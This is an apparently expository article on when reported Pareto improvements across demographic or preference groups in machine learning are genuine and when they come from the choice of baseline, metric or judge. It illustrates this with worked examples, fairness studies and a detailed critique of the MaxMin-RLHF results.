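# When Reported Pareto Improvements Across Groups Are Real and When They Come From the Evaluation

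## What it means for one group to gain and no other to lose

A machine learning model can do well on average and badly for some of the people it serves. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) gives the example of a hospital whose diagnostic algorithm is right for 90% of the patients in one group and 50% of those in another. Researchers have proposed many ways to train or adjust a model so that the worse-served group does better. Most of them risk making things worse for somebody else, so authors most like to report a gain for one group with no loss for any other. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement.

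*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models for people who want different things from them, gives a typical report. It says its method raised a measure of success for minority groups by over 33% "without compromising the performance of majority groups". To check a sentence like that, a reader needs several details it leaves out. These include which earlier model is the baseline for gains and losses, what number measures how well a group is served (its group outcome), and who or what judged the answers behind that number. The reader also needs to know who sorted people into groups, by what rule, and how large a loss still counts as no loss.

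*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way of retraining an image classifier on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs. Accuracy on the group of photographs it had classified least accurately rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by between one and two percentage points. Some readers would consider the gain well worth the small loss, while others would see it as helping one group at the expense of others. The experiment used only one random seed, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

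Which outcome is measured for each group can matter just as much. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), one correction method classified many more minority samples correctly and kept majority accuracy high, but the model's confidence scores fell. That drop would matter to a clinic that acts only on confident predictions, though not to one that reads only the predicted label. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted language models to 13 demographic groups. The models matched the groups' opinions better, by uneven amounts, but their sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) also shifted, in a different pattern for each group.

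### The numbers that stand for a group

Group accuracy is the share of a group's cases that a model gets right. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some rate, which can be the overall error rate or the rate of one kind of error. Liang and colleagues cite a tool for predicting criminal reoffending whose false-positive rate was twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. A false positive here is a person the tool flagged who did not reoffend. Two analysts who pick different rates can measure different gaps in the same model.

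Written answers rarely come with an answer key, so developers of language models rely on people's preferences instead. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a model on good example answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, which scores answers as those people would. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

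$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is 50%. If the first answer's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%. In the final step, developers train the language model to write answers that get high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with.

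If groups disagree, a single reward model mostly learns the preferences of whichever group supplied most of the data. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PAFO* using DSP, a preference dataset they arranged so that 85% of users held majority tastes. A standard reward model predicted the majority's choices 78.76% of the time and the minority's 31.47% of the time, well below chance. One response is maximin training, which in MaxMin-RLHF means fitting a separate reward model for each group and then training the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the least.

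To compare finished language models, researchers often put two answers side by side and ask a judge which is better. The judge may be a person or another language model; in the second case researchers speak of an LLM judge. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins against a fixed opponent, and 50% means the two are level. Researchers can compute it for each group separately. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does so by language, defining the cost of safety training for speakers of language $L$ as

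$$Cost_L = P(M_{unaligned} \succ M_{aligned} \mid L),$$

the rate at which the model without safety training beats the safety-trained one on helpfulness. The paper then subtracts the figure for English. A positive difference shows that speakers of $L$ fared worse than English speakers. It does not show that they lost. If the cost were 45% in one language and 40% in English, the safety-trained model would still be winning in both.

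### Improvement, dominance and the frontier

Write $U_g(m)$ for the outcome of group $g$ under model $m$, with higher numbers better. Model $m$ is a Pareto improvement on the baseline $m_0$ when

$$U_g(m) \ge U_g(m_0) \text{ for every group } g, \quad \text{and} \quad U_h(m) > U_h(m_0) \text{ for at least one group } h.$$

Dominance is defined the same way for any two models, whether or not one of them is the baseline. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates, so starting from a model on the frontier, one group can gain only if another loses. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) describes a classifier on the frontier as one that does "no unnecessary harm". A richer class of models or better input data can move the frontier by changing which models are achievable.

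The accuracies below are invented. Group A makes up 80% of users and group B the other 20%.

| Model | Group A accuracy | Group B accuracy | Overall accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 70 | 86.0 | 20 |
| Model P | 90 | 76 | 87.2 | 14 |
| Model Q | 89 | 80 | 87.2 | 9 |

Model P is a Pareto improvement on the baseline because B gains six points and A stays the same. P and Q do not dominate each other, since A does better under P and B does better under Q. If no other models are possible, P and Q together form the frontier, but Q is not a Pareto improvement on the baseline because A loses a point. A proof that a method reaches the frontier therefore does not show whether any group did worse than at baseline. Maximin training would produce Q, because its worse-off group scores 80, compared with 76 under P.

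The loss can be much larger than a point. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. They tried minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap for any group between the model's performance and that of the best model for that group alone. For non-white workers, the resulting model captured 82% of the possible improvement over guessing the average income, but for white workers it did worse than that guess.

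Many trained models fall short of the Pareto frontier, which leaves room for genuine Pareto improvements. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) added a standard fairness penalty to a model of employment among men and women. In all three samples, the penalty led to dominated models, meaning that other available models were better for one group and no worse for the other.

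### Two claims that share a name

So far "Pareto" has referred to the outcomes of groups. Much of the fairness literature uses the word for a trade-off between two summary numbers, accuracy and unfairness, and *FairPOT* (2025) notes that both usages are current. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the frontier is between the decision-maker's utility and a measure of group fairness. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between groups' rates of favourable decisions, with accuracy close to its earlier level. These trade-offs are reasonable to study, but the summary numbers don't show whether a particular group lost.

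Model Q leaves group A worse off than the baseline does, yet both summary numbers improve. Overall accuracy rises from 86.0 to 87.2, and the gap falls from 20 to 9. If A loses $d$ points and B gains $k$, overall accuracy changes by $0.2k - 0.8d$, which is positive whenever B gains more than four times what A loses. The gap narrows by $k + d$ as long as A stays ahead, so A's loss improves the fairness score. Judged on the summary numbers alone, Q is better than P because it has the same overall accuracy and a smaller gap.

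A Pareto improvement can also widen the gap between groups. A model that scored 94 for A and 71 for B would improve on the baseline for both groups but widen the gap to 23 points.

Some authors require both kinds of improvement at once. Liang and colleagues count one algorithm as better than another only if neither group's error rises, the gap between them does not widen, and at least one of these three figures strictly improves. A gap can also close through levelling down, where the better-off group gets worse and the other gains nothing. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, build on this definition in a statistical test of whether an algorithm already in use could be made fairer without losing accuracy. They require accuracy to improve for both groups, which is stricter than requiring it to improve for the population as a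 whole, partly because population shares may be the wrong weights. In lending, for example, a mistake about a creditworthy borrower may cost more in a wealthier group.

Under their definition, a new algorithm must bring group $g$'s accuracy above $1 + \Delta_g$ times its old value, where the analyst chooses $\Delta_g$. A negative $\Delta_g$ permits a small loss. Model Q keeps about 98.9% of group A's old accuracy, so it passes with $\Delta_A = -0.02$ and fails with $\Delta_A = -0.01$. Statisticians call a permitted loss that is fixed in advance a non-inferiority margin.

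### Real, false and uninformative claims

A Pareto improvement is real when the groups actually received the reported results, so that a sound second measurement of the same outcome would find the improvement again. An evaluation artifact is a pattern of gains and losses that comes from how someone measured or compared the systems. For example, a biased judge might credit a group with a gain it never had or miss a real one.

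A claim of Pareto improvement is false if some group lost relative to the stated baseline. It is uninformative if no group lost but the baseline was the wrong one to use. Suppose a company already runs Model P, and its researchers present a new model that scores lower than Model P for both groups. The new model scores 88 for group A and 75 for group B, so it is a Pareto improvement over an undertrained model that scores 85 and 70. That claim is true, yet switching from Model P to the new model would hurt both groups. Better measurement can expose a false claim, but the scores here are already correct, and only a comparison with Model P would reveal the problem.

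The same caution applies to formal guarantees. Han and colleagues prove that their method harms no group relative to a baseline predictor, which in their examples guesses the average or the most common answer. This guarantee is useful, since minimax regret failed to meet it in North Dakota. But it gives little protection to a group that a good model already serves, because the group could end up worse off than it is now and still do no worse than the baseline.

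The PAFO results show that whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement can depend on the baseline. On DSP, Zhao, Ni and colleagues' model reached 74.47% accuracy for the minority and 78.72% for the majority. Compared with the standard reward model, the minority gained 43.0 points and the majority lost 0.04, or four comparisons in ten thousand. Zhao, Ni and colleagues describe majority accuracy as "essentially preserved", which seems fair. Compared with a rival method that penalises differences between users, the minority gained 5.3 points and the majority lost 0.26. Both groups gained compared with each of the other four methods. One of those is P-RLHF, the personalised method that PAFO extends, over which the minority gained 4.8 points and the majority 0.3. This comparison is the best guide to what the new training method added, because P-RLHF already achieved about 38 of the minority's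 43-point gain over the standard reward model.

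## When such an improvement is possible

A Pareto improvement over a baseline exists only if the baseline lies off the Pareto frontier. In practice, it is hard to decide which models count as achievable, and that decision can change whether the baseline lies off the frontier, even in a very small case.

### Three answers and two groups

Suppose a language model often gets a question on which two groups of users disagree, and it can give one of three answers. Answer A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Answer B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Answer C is a compromise worth 0.7 to each group. The baseline model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time.

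| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: A 90%, B 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Always C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A two thirds, C one third | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A for group 1, B for group 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model cannot tell the groups apart, maximin training would select C, because no other policy gives the worse-off group as much as 0.7. Group 2 gains 0.6 and group 1 loses 0.2. This is not a Pareto improvement, although many people would approve of the exchange.

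A more modest change leaves neither group worse off. If the model gives C with probability $c$ and A otherwise, group 1 gets $1 - 0.3c$ and group 2 gets $0.7c$, so neither group loses as long as $c$ is between 1/7 and 1/3. At $c = 1/3$, group 1 stays at 0.90 and group 2 rises from 0.10 to 0.23. This improvement is real but small, and it is the most group 2 can gain without making group 1 worse off.

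Maximin training therefore does not promise that nobody loses. If the baseline is among the models that training can reach, and training finds the best of them, the promise is

$$\min_g U_g(m) \ge \min_g U_g(m_0).$$

The guarantee is that every group ends up at or above the baseline level of the worst-off group. In the example that level is 0.10, so the guarantee would allow group 1 to fall from 0.90 to 0.10. When a paper reports that maximin training did not make the majority worse off, that is an experimental finding and needs its own evidence.

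In this example, whether a Pareto improvement is possible also depends on what the developer can make the model do. If the model has to give the same answer every time, no answer is a Pareto improvement over the baseline, because A hurts group 2, while B and C hurt group 1. If the model can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give each group its favourite answer, and both get 1.

### Better information about one group

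In *Algorithm Design*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026, Liang and colleagues give an example in which no improvement is possible for either group. An algorithm sees only a yes-or-no score for each person and must predict a yes-or-no outcome. The score matches the outcome for three quarters of the Red group and two thirds of the Blue group. Predicting that the outcome equals the score is the best rule for both groups, with errors of 25% for Red and 33% for Blue. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed, because Blue has the higher error even under the rule that is best for Blue.

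A better score would help Blue. If someone measured Blue people as accurately as Red people, the same rule would give both groups an error of 25%, and Red would lose nothing. Liang and colleagues mention medicine as a field where such a gap in accuracy could arise, because hospitals may record data more accurately for high-income patients. More records of the same kind would not help Blue, since the algorithm already uses the best rule. They would help if the score were informative enough but the developer had seen too few members of a group to find the right rule for them.

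Commercial face analysis had a lot of room for improvement in 2017, when the Gender Shades audit tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, identified the gender of people in photographs. The audit used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Error for lighter-skinned men, already the group with the lowest error in most of the products, stayed the same or fell by up to 0.3 points.

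The largest gains went to the worst-served group, and results for lighter-skinned men did not get worse. The baseline is sensible because it is the product that each company was selling before. The companies could not have tuned their products to the test photographs, because the auditors had not yet shared them.

Face++ is a less clear case than the other two. In 2017 its lowest error was for darker-skinned men, but by August 2018 its error for lighter-skinned men was lower. The error for lighter-skinned men had fallen by at most 0.3 points, so the error for darker-skinned men must have fallen by less than that, and it may have risen. The auditors also left out any face that a product failed to detect, so a product that stopped detecting its hardest faces would have appeared to improve.

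The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.52 percentage points at Microsoft, but only from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% at Amazon and 22.50% at Kairos, so both companies probably had room for the same kind of improvement. These results are eight years old and are no guide to current products, but they show that slack can be large in systems already on sale.

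### Letting the model use group membership

The same fact can predict different outcomes in different groups. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a lender sees how often borrowers have changed address. High-income borrowers may move for better jobs and low-income borrowers because of evictions, so frequent moves suggest that the first group will repay and the second will not. A model that uses only the number of moves must make wrong predictions for one of the two groups.

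If the model also sees which group a borrower belongs to, the conflict disappears. Liang and colleagues prove that the set of achievable error pairs is then a rectangle, because the choice of rule for one group doesn't limit the choice for the other. Both groups can reach their lowest possible error at once, so the Pareto frontier for group outcomes is a single point. Any model that leaves a group above its minimum error can be improved for that group without raising the other group's error.

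That result assumes the designer knows the true pattern in each group. In practice, developers estimate the patterns from samples, and adding a column for group membership may not be enough. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) showed that naive use of such a column still forces a trade-off between groups' accuracy. The paper proposed learning a separate classifier for each group, which it called decoupling.

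*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which groups A and B have about 600 records each, and the features that predict a positive label in A predict a negative one in B. A pooled model, which ignores group membership, follows the pattern in A because A has four more records. Its error is 33% for A and 67% for B. If the developer forces the model to be equally accurate for both groups, each has an error of 50%, which is better for B but worse for A. Separate models have an error of 33% for each group. Compared with the pooled model, they halve B's error without raising A's.

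Ustun and colleagues set two conditions for using separate models. Write $R_z(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ on new cases from group $z$, $h_z$ for the classifier assigned to that group, and $h_0$ for the pooled model. The conditions are

$$R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_{z'}) \quad \text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

The first condition, called rationality, is the no-loss half of a Pareto improvement. It requires that no group do worse than it would with the pooled model. The second, envy-freeness, requires that no group would do better with another group's classifier. If both hold, and people want accurate predictions, most members of each group have no reason to hide or misstate their membership.

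Separate models meet both conditions automatically on the training data, provided each one has the lowest possible error for its group there. New cases are harder, because a model fitted to a small group may have learned accidents of the sample. Ustun and colleagues prove that the conditions hold on new cases with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if every group has enough training examples:

$$n_z \ge \frac{64 \ln |H| + 4 \ln (2|Z|^2/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon_z^2}.$$

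Here $n_z$ is the number of examples from group $z$, $|H|$ is the number of classifiers the developer could have chosen, and $|Z|$ is the number of groups. The margin $\hat\varepsilon_z$, which must be positive, is the smallest amount by which the group's own classifier beats the pooled model and the other groups' classifiers on the training data. With two groups, 1,000 possible classifiers, a margin of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, each group needs about 46,000 examples. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller samples may work, but the small groups that most need protection will often have too few examples for the theorem to apply.

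For this reason, their method also checks its results on data held back from training. It splits the population into finer groups, trains a classifier for each, and rejects any arrangement that significantly harms a group. On test data from five datasets, the main version of the method produced no statistically significant violation of either condition. In data on sleep apnea, the group that benefited most gained 30.8 points of accuracy over the pooled model. In data on rearrest, the largest gain was only 2.2 points. On the same rearrest data, fitting a separate logistic regression for each of the six groups gave one group a gain of 11.5 points but produced three violations. Separate models can therefore create real Pareto improvements, but can also harm people if the developer doesn't check them.

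Ustun and colleagues intend their approach for medicine, and they accept that in hiring or sentencing, treating people differently by group may itself be wrongful discrimination. Many developers also don't know which group a person belongs to. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues the same no-harm aim without access to sensitive attributes such as race or gender.

### Architectures, labels and equally accurate models

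A different architecture can also move the frontier. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) defines the frontier for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness gaps separately for each network structure, such as ResNet-50, a common image classifier. A model can therefore be on the frontier for its own architecture while another architecture would serve every group better.

Chai and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had placed the frontier too low, so some fairness methods seemed to exceed it. No achievable model can exceed the true frontier, so when a method appears to, the frontier was most likely estimated poorly.

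Their own estimate depends on the strong assumption that no fairness method can make a model more accurate for a group than ordinary training would, whether on everyone's data or on that group's data alone. If so, anyone who reports a large gain for a minority should check whether a model trained only on the minority does just as well. But the assumption seems doubtful for small groups, because the most accurate model for a small group may be one trained on everyone's data with extra weight on the group's own records.

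In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley and colleagues (2023) used an automated search over architectures and training settings for face recognition. On two standard face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2, they found networks with higher accuracy and lower measured unfairness than the usual ones. This is good evidence that architecture matters. But both measures summarize results across groups, so one group may still have done worse, as group A did under Model Q in the earlier table.

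Wrong labels are another possible source of slack. If clerks entered the wrong outcome for many of group B's training cases, correcting those entries could help B without affecting A. But the test labels may be wrong too. If 10% of B's test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% on B, and a model that has learned to repeat the clerks' mistakes could score higher. Correcting the training labels could then lower B's measured accuracy even though the model's predictions had improved.

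Developers also often find several models with the same overall accuracy that treat groups differently. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so if two models tie overall, as P and Q did, and one is more accurate for group B, it must be less accurate for at least one other group. Developers can choose between tied models without making any group worse off only when they are comparing some other outcome, such as the kind of mistake the model makes.

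A developer who knows which group each person belongs to can combine tied models. Using P for group A and Q for group B gives accuracies of 90 and 80, which is better than either model alone. The gain in practice varies a lot, and in one careful test there was none.

### When there are only so many places

That test comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

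- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to 500 people at risk of going to jail
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded on the website DonorsChoose

The first three were projects with government agencies. For the fourth, the researchers invented a programme around public data.

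In each case a model ranks the candidates and the programme helps those at the top. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who had the need. They measured fairness by recall, the share of a group's members in need whom the programme reaches. Before any correction, recall was unequal in every case. In the Kansas data it was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The researchers set a separate cut-off score for each group so that recall was equal, and kept the total number selected the same.

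Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, and the differences were not statistically significant. Choosing the best model for each group separately gave no clear benefit over adjusting a single good model. In Kansas, every model the researchers tried had a significant disparity before adjustment, so the agency could not have solved the problem by choosing a better model from the start.

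If the programme selects the same number of people with the same precision, it reaches the same number of people in need. Any additional person in need it reaches in one group therefore replaces one in another, so the change cannot be a Pareto improvement.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a programme selects 500 people, 250 of whom are in need, and each of two groups has 1,000 members in need. The programme first reaches 150 people in need in one group and 100 in the other, so recall is 15% and 10%. After the correction, it reaches 125 in each. Precision is still 50%, but 25 people in the first group have lost a place they needed. That may well be the fairer outcome. The study is strong evidence that equalising recall reduces these programmes' efficiency very little, but it is not evidence that every group did at least as well as before.

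Both groups do gain if the baseline is random selection. In Kansas, about 12% of the people on record went to jail within a year, and the models found such people at more than four times the rate of random selection. Since the adjusted model reaches the groups about equally, each group's recall is roughly four times what it would be if the county drew names at random. A county can therefore claim a Pareto improvement if it currently has no better method than random choice, but not if it already uses the unadjusted model.

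### Dividing the gain

When there is slack, many Pareto improvements are usually possible, and someone has to choose among them. In the three-answer example, giving C one seventh of the time raises group 1 to 0.96 and leaves group 2 at 0.10, while giving C one third of the time raises only group 2.

Han and colleagues treat this choice as a bargain between groups. For each group they ask what fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline a model delivers:

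$$\rho_g(m) = \frac{U_g(m) - U_g(m_0)}{U_g^* - U_g(m_0)}.$$

Here $U_g^*$ is the best outcome any achievable model could give group $g$. Han and colleagues call $\rho_g$ relative improvement, and they pick the model whose lowest $\rho_g$ is as high as possible. In the three-answer example, with a best possible outcome of 1 for each group, this model gives C about 29% of the time. The groups' outcomes are 0.91 and 0.21, and each group gets about 12% of its largest possible improvement.

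With two groups, this is the same rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for two parties dividing a gain. The baseline corresponds to what each party would get if talks broke down. The baseline has a relative improvement of zero for every group, so the chosen model's lowest relative improvement cannot be negative, and no group can end up below the baseline. This argument works only if the baseline is one of the models the developer could have chosen.

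An example from the paper shows how the rule differs from the alternatives. Two groups share one prediction line, whose slope should be 2 for group 1 and 7 for group 2. Group 2's outcomes are noisier. The baseline is a flat line that predicts the average for everyone. The table gives each group's mean squared error, so lower is better. The maximin row gives the errors from the kind of training discussed above, in the same set-up.

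| Rule | Slope | Group 1 error | Group 2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Maximin training | 5.3 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Minimax regret | 4.5 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Relative improvement | 3.1 | 2.2 | 24.1 |

Maximin training more than doubles group 1's error, because it keeps helping the noisier group until the two errors are equal. Minimax regret also leaves group 1 worse off than the flat line. Only relative improvement helps both groups, each by 69% of what was possible. Protecting group 1 in this way leaves group 2 with an error of 24.1, compared with 15.3 under minimax regret.

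The rule needs no common unit for comparing groups. If someone measured group 2's losses in cents instead of dollars, the chosen model would stay the same. This helps when a point of accuracy matters more to one group than another. But the rule still rests on a moral judgement that groups do equally well when they get equal fractions of their own best achievable outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the data and models available. If a hospital keeps poor records for one group, that group's best achievable outcome is low, and a model that gives every group 69% of its best counts as treating them equally.

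With more than two groups, raising the lowest fraction as far as possible can leave room to raise other groups' fractions. Han and colleagues then raise the second-lowest fraction as far as they can, then the third-lowest, and so on.

They also state that, with two groups, a richer set of models cannot harm either one. This is true if each group's best achievable outcome stays the same, but it can fail otherwise. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, if the baseline gives both groups nothing, the rule picks C and each group gets 0.7. If we add an answer D that is worth nothing to group 1 and 10 to group 2, the rule switches to giving A half the time and D half the time, because that delivers half of each group's best outcome. Group 2 now gets 5, and group 1 drops from 0.7 to 0.5. Both groups are still above the original baseline, but group 1 is worse off if C was already in use.

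## A worked case: a minority gain reported with no majority loss

Chakraborty and colleagues claim that minority groups gained over 33% with no loss for the majority. Maximin training does not itself protect the majority, so the claim rests entirely on their experiments. It appears in the abstract of a preprint, but not in the abstract they published in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

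### Training for the worst-off cluster

The method infers the groups from a record of which answers each annotator preferred. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between sorting data into clusters and refitting a model of each cluster.

1. The developer decides how many clusters there are and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each annotator joins the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
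3. The developer refits each reward model on the choices of the annotators now in its cluster.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the clusters settle.
5. The language model writes answers, and the developer finds the cluster whose reward model gives them the lowest average score.
6. A training update moves the language model towards answers that this cluster prefers. The process then returns to step 5, where a different cluster may now be the worst off.

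In step 2, suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 0.7, and the other gives each 0.4. The ten choices together are about 270 times as likely under the first model, so the annotator joins the first cluster.

Steps 5 and 6 pursue the objective

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

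where $\pi$ is the language model and $r_u$ is the reward model for cluster $u$. The last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every score from one cluster's reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged. But that cluster might no longer count as the worst off. Developers therefore need to put the clusters' rewards on a common scale, and their choice of scale can decide whom the training helps.

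Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using film reviews from IMDb. In their simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be positive and short, so this test left plenty of room for a Pareto improvement.

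### What the theorem shows about a single reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result about training with one reward model. The model learns the average of everyone's preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. Suppose 80% of the data comes from a group that prefers the first of two answers 90% of the time, and 20% from a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The model learns a 74% probability that the first answer is preferred, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority.

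The theorem is about the alignment gap, which is how much worse group $u$ does under the single-reward model than under a model trained for that group alone:

$$\text{Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}).$$

Here $F_u$ is the average reward by the group's own standards, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the conference paper, Chakraborty and colleagues state that the gap is at least some constant times the group's average disagreement with the other groups, weighted by their shares of the data. This bound can fail with three or more groups. Suppose three equally large groups prefer the first answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The pooled average is 50%, so a single reward model fits the middle group perfectly, even though that group disagrees with both of the others.

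A version from December 2024 acknowledges a bug in the earlier lemma. Its appendix proves a narrower result, which applies to the group with the most distinctive preferences:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The left side is the distance between the parameters of the single reward model and those of the group's own reward model. On the right, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\varepsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and $D$ limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer. The alignment gap is at least a constant times the square of the distance on the left. (The final formula in the appendix omits the square, but the preceding steps require it.) A single reward model is therefore likely to represent a small group with unusual tastes badly, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not help.

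The theorem compares the single-reward model with a model tailored to one group, so a gap does not mean the group lost anything relative to a baseline. In the earlier example with three answers, a model that always gives the compromise leaves each group 0.3 below its ideal, and maximin training would choose that model. When groups want different answers, any single model leaves a gap for at least one group. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single model, and the theorem does not show that its gaps are smaller or that the majority loses nothing.

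The theorem also gives little information about the size of the gap. Its constant includes the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of answer features, which is zero whenever one feature duplicates another. In that case the theorem implies only that the gap is not negative.

### Three pairs of opposed groups

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues defined three pairs of groups by writing a short preference prompt for each group. The two groups in each pair have nearly opposite preferences.

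| Pair | One group prefers | The other group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Answers that an elementary school student can easily understand | Answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand |
| P2 | Short answers that get to the point | Very informative answers with all the background |
| P3 | Friendly, funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

The study used GPT-4 instead of human participants. GPT-4 produced the annotations by following the preference prompts and later judged the finished models, so the same model supplied the target preferences and scored the results. Each group's outcome was the win rate against Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4 on that group's behalf.

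One answer can hardly be both easy for a child and impenetrable to anyone without a doctorate. If both groups' win rates rise, the model has probably either improved in a way that both prompts reward, such as general quality, or now gives answers that suit one group on some questions and the other group on others. The win rates alone don't show which of these happened.

### How the baseline changes the headline

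For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained ordinary single-reward models on different mixes of the two groups' preference data. In a 1:1 mix the groups supply equal amounts, and in a 10:1 mix the majority supplies ten times as much. For the minority in P1, the MaxMin-RLHF model had a win rate of 60.00%. The size of the improvement depends on which single-reward model is used as the baseline.

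| Baseline | Minority win rate in P1 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 10:1 mix | 45.08 | 14.92 | 33% |
| Tulu2-7B itself | 50.00 by definition | 10.00 | 20% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 mix | 51.97 | 8.03 | 15% |

The abstract does not explain how "over 33%" was calculated. The figure matches the 10:1 row, which suggests it comes from there. If so, the headline figure is a relative gain for one minority group, which sounds much larger than the absolute gain of 15 percentage points. The gain is also measured against a model that this minority liked less than the one the researchers started with.

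The 10:1 baseline is reasonable for a company whose annotators split 10:1, since ordinary RLHF would give it roughly that model and it would want to know whether MaxMin-RLHF does better. But measuring what the method adds requires training both models on the same mix of preferences. If MaxMin-RLHF learned from balanced data, comparing it with the 10:1 baseline would credit the method with an improvement that came partly from the data. The fair comparison would then be with the 1:1 baseline, where the gain is 8 points.

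Moving from the 10:1 mix to the 1:1 mix, without any new method, raised the minority's win rate in P1 by 6.89 points, or 46% of the difference between the 10:1 baseline and MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly as the mix changed.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
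| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in minority accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, where it falls below chance. The majority gains six points from that step and nothing from any further imbalance. A developer with a 10:1 dataset could therefore move to 2:1 and raise measured accuracy for both groups, by 1.2 points for the majority and 6.8 for the minority. Moving to 1:1 would help the minority far more but leave majority accuracy 4.8 points lower than at 10:1.

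The majority's results also depend on the baseline. In all three pairs, the majority's win rate was higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 baseline. The minority in P1 gained too, so the result for that pair is a Pareto improvement over the 10:1 baseline, at least as GPT-4 scored it. But in every pair, the majority did 0.28 to 1.05 percentage points worse than under the single-reward model that served it best.

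Strictly speaking, then, the majority did lose something compared with the best baseline, but there are two reasons not to make much of it. With 50 test prompts, one point corresponds to half a prompt, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. Picking the best of several baselines after seeing the results also favours whichever one was lucky.

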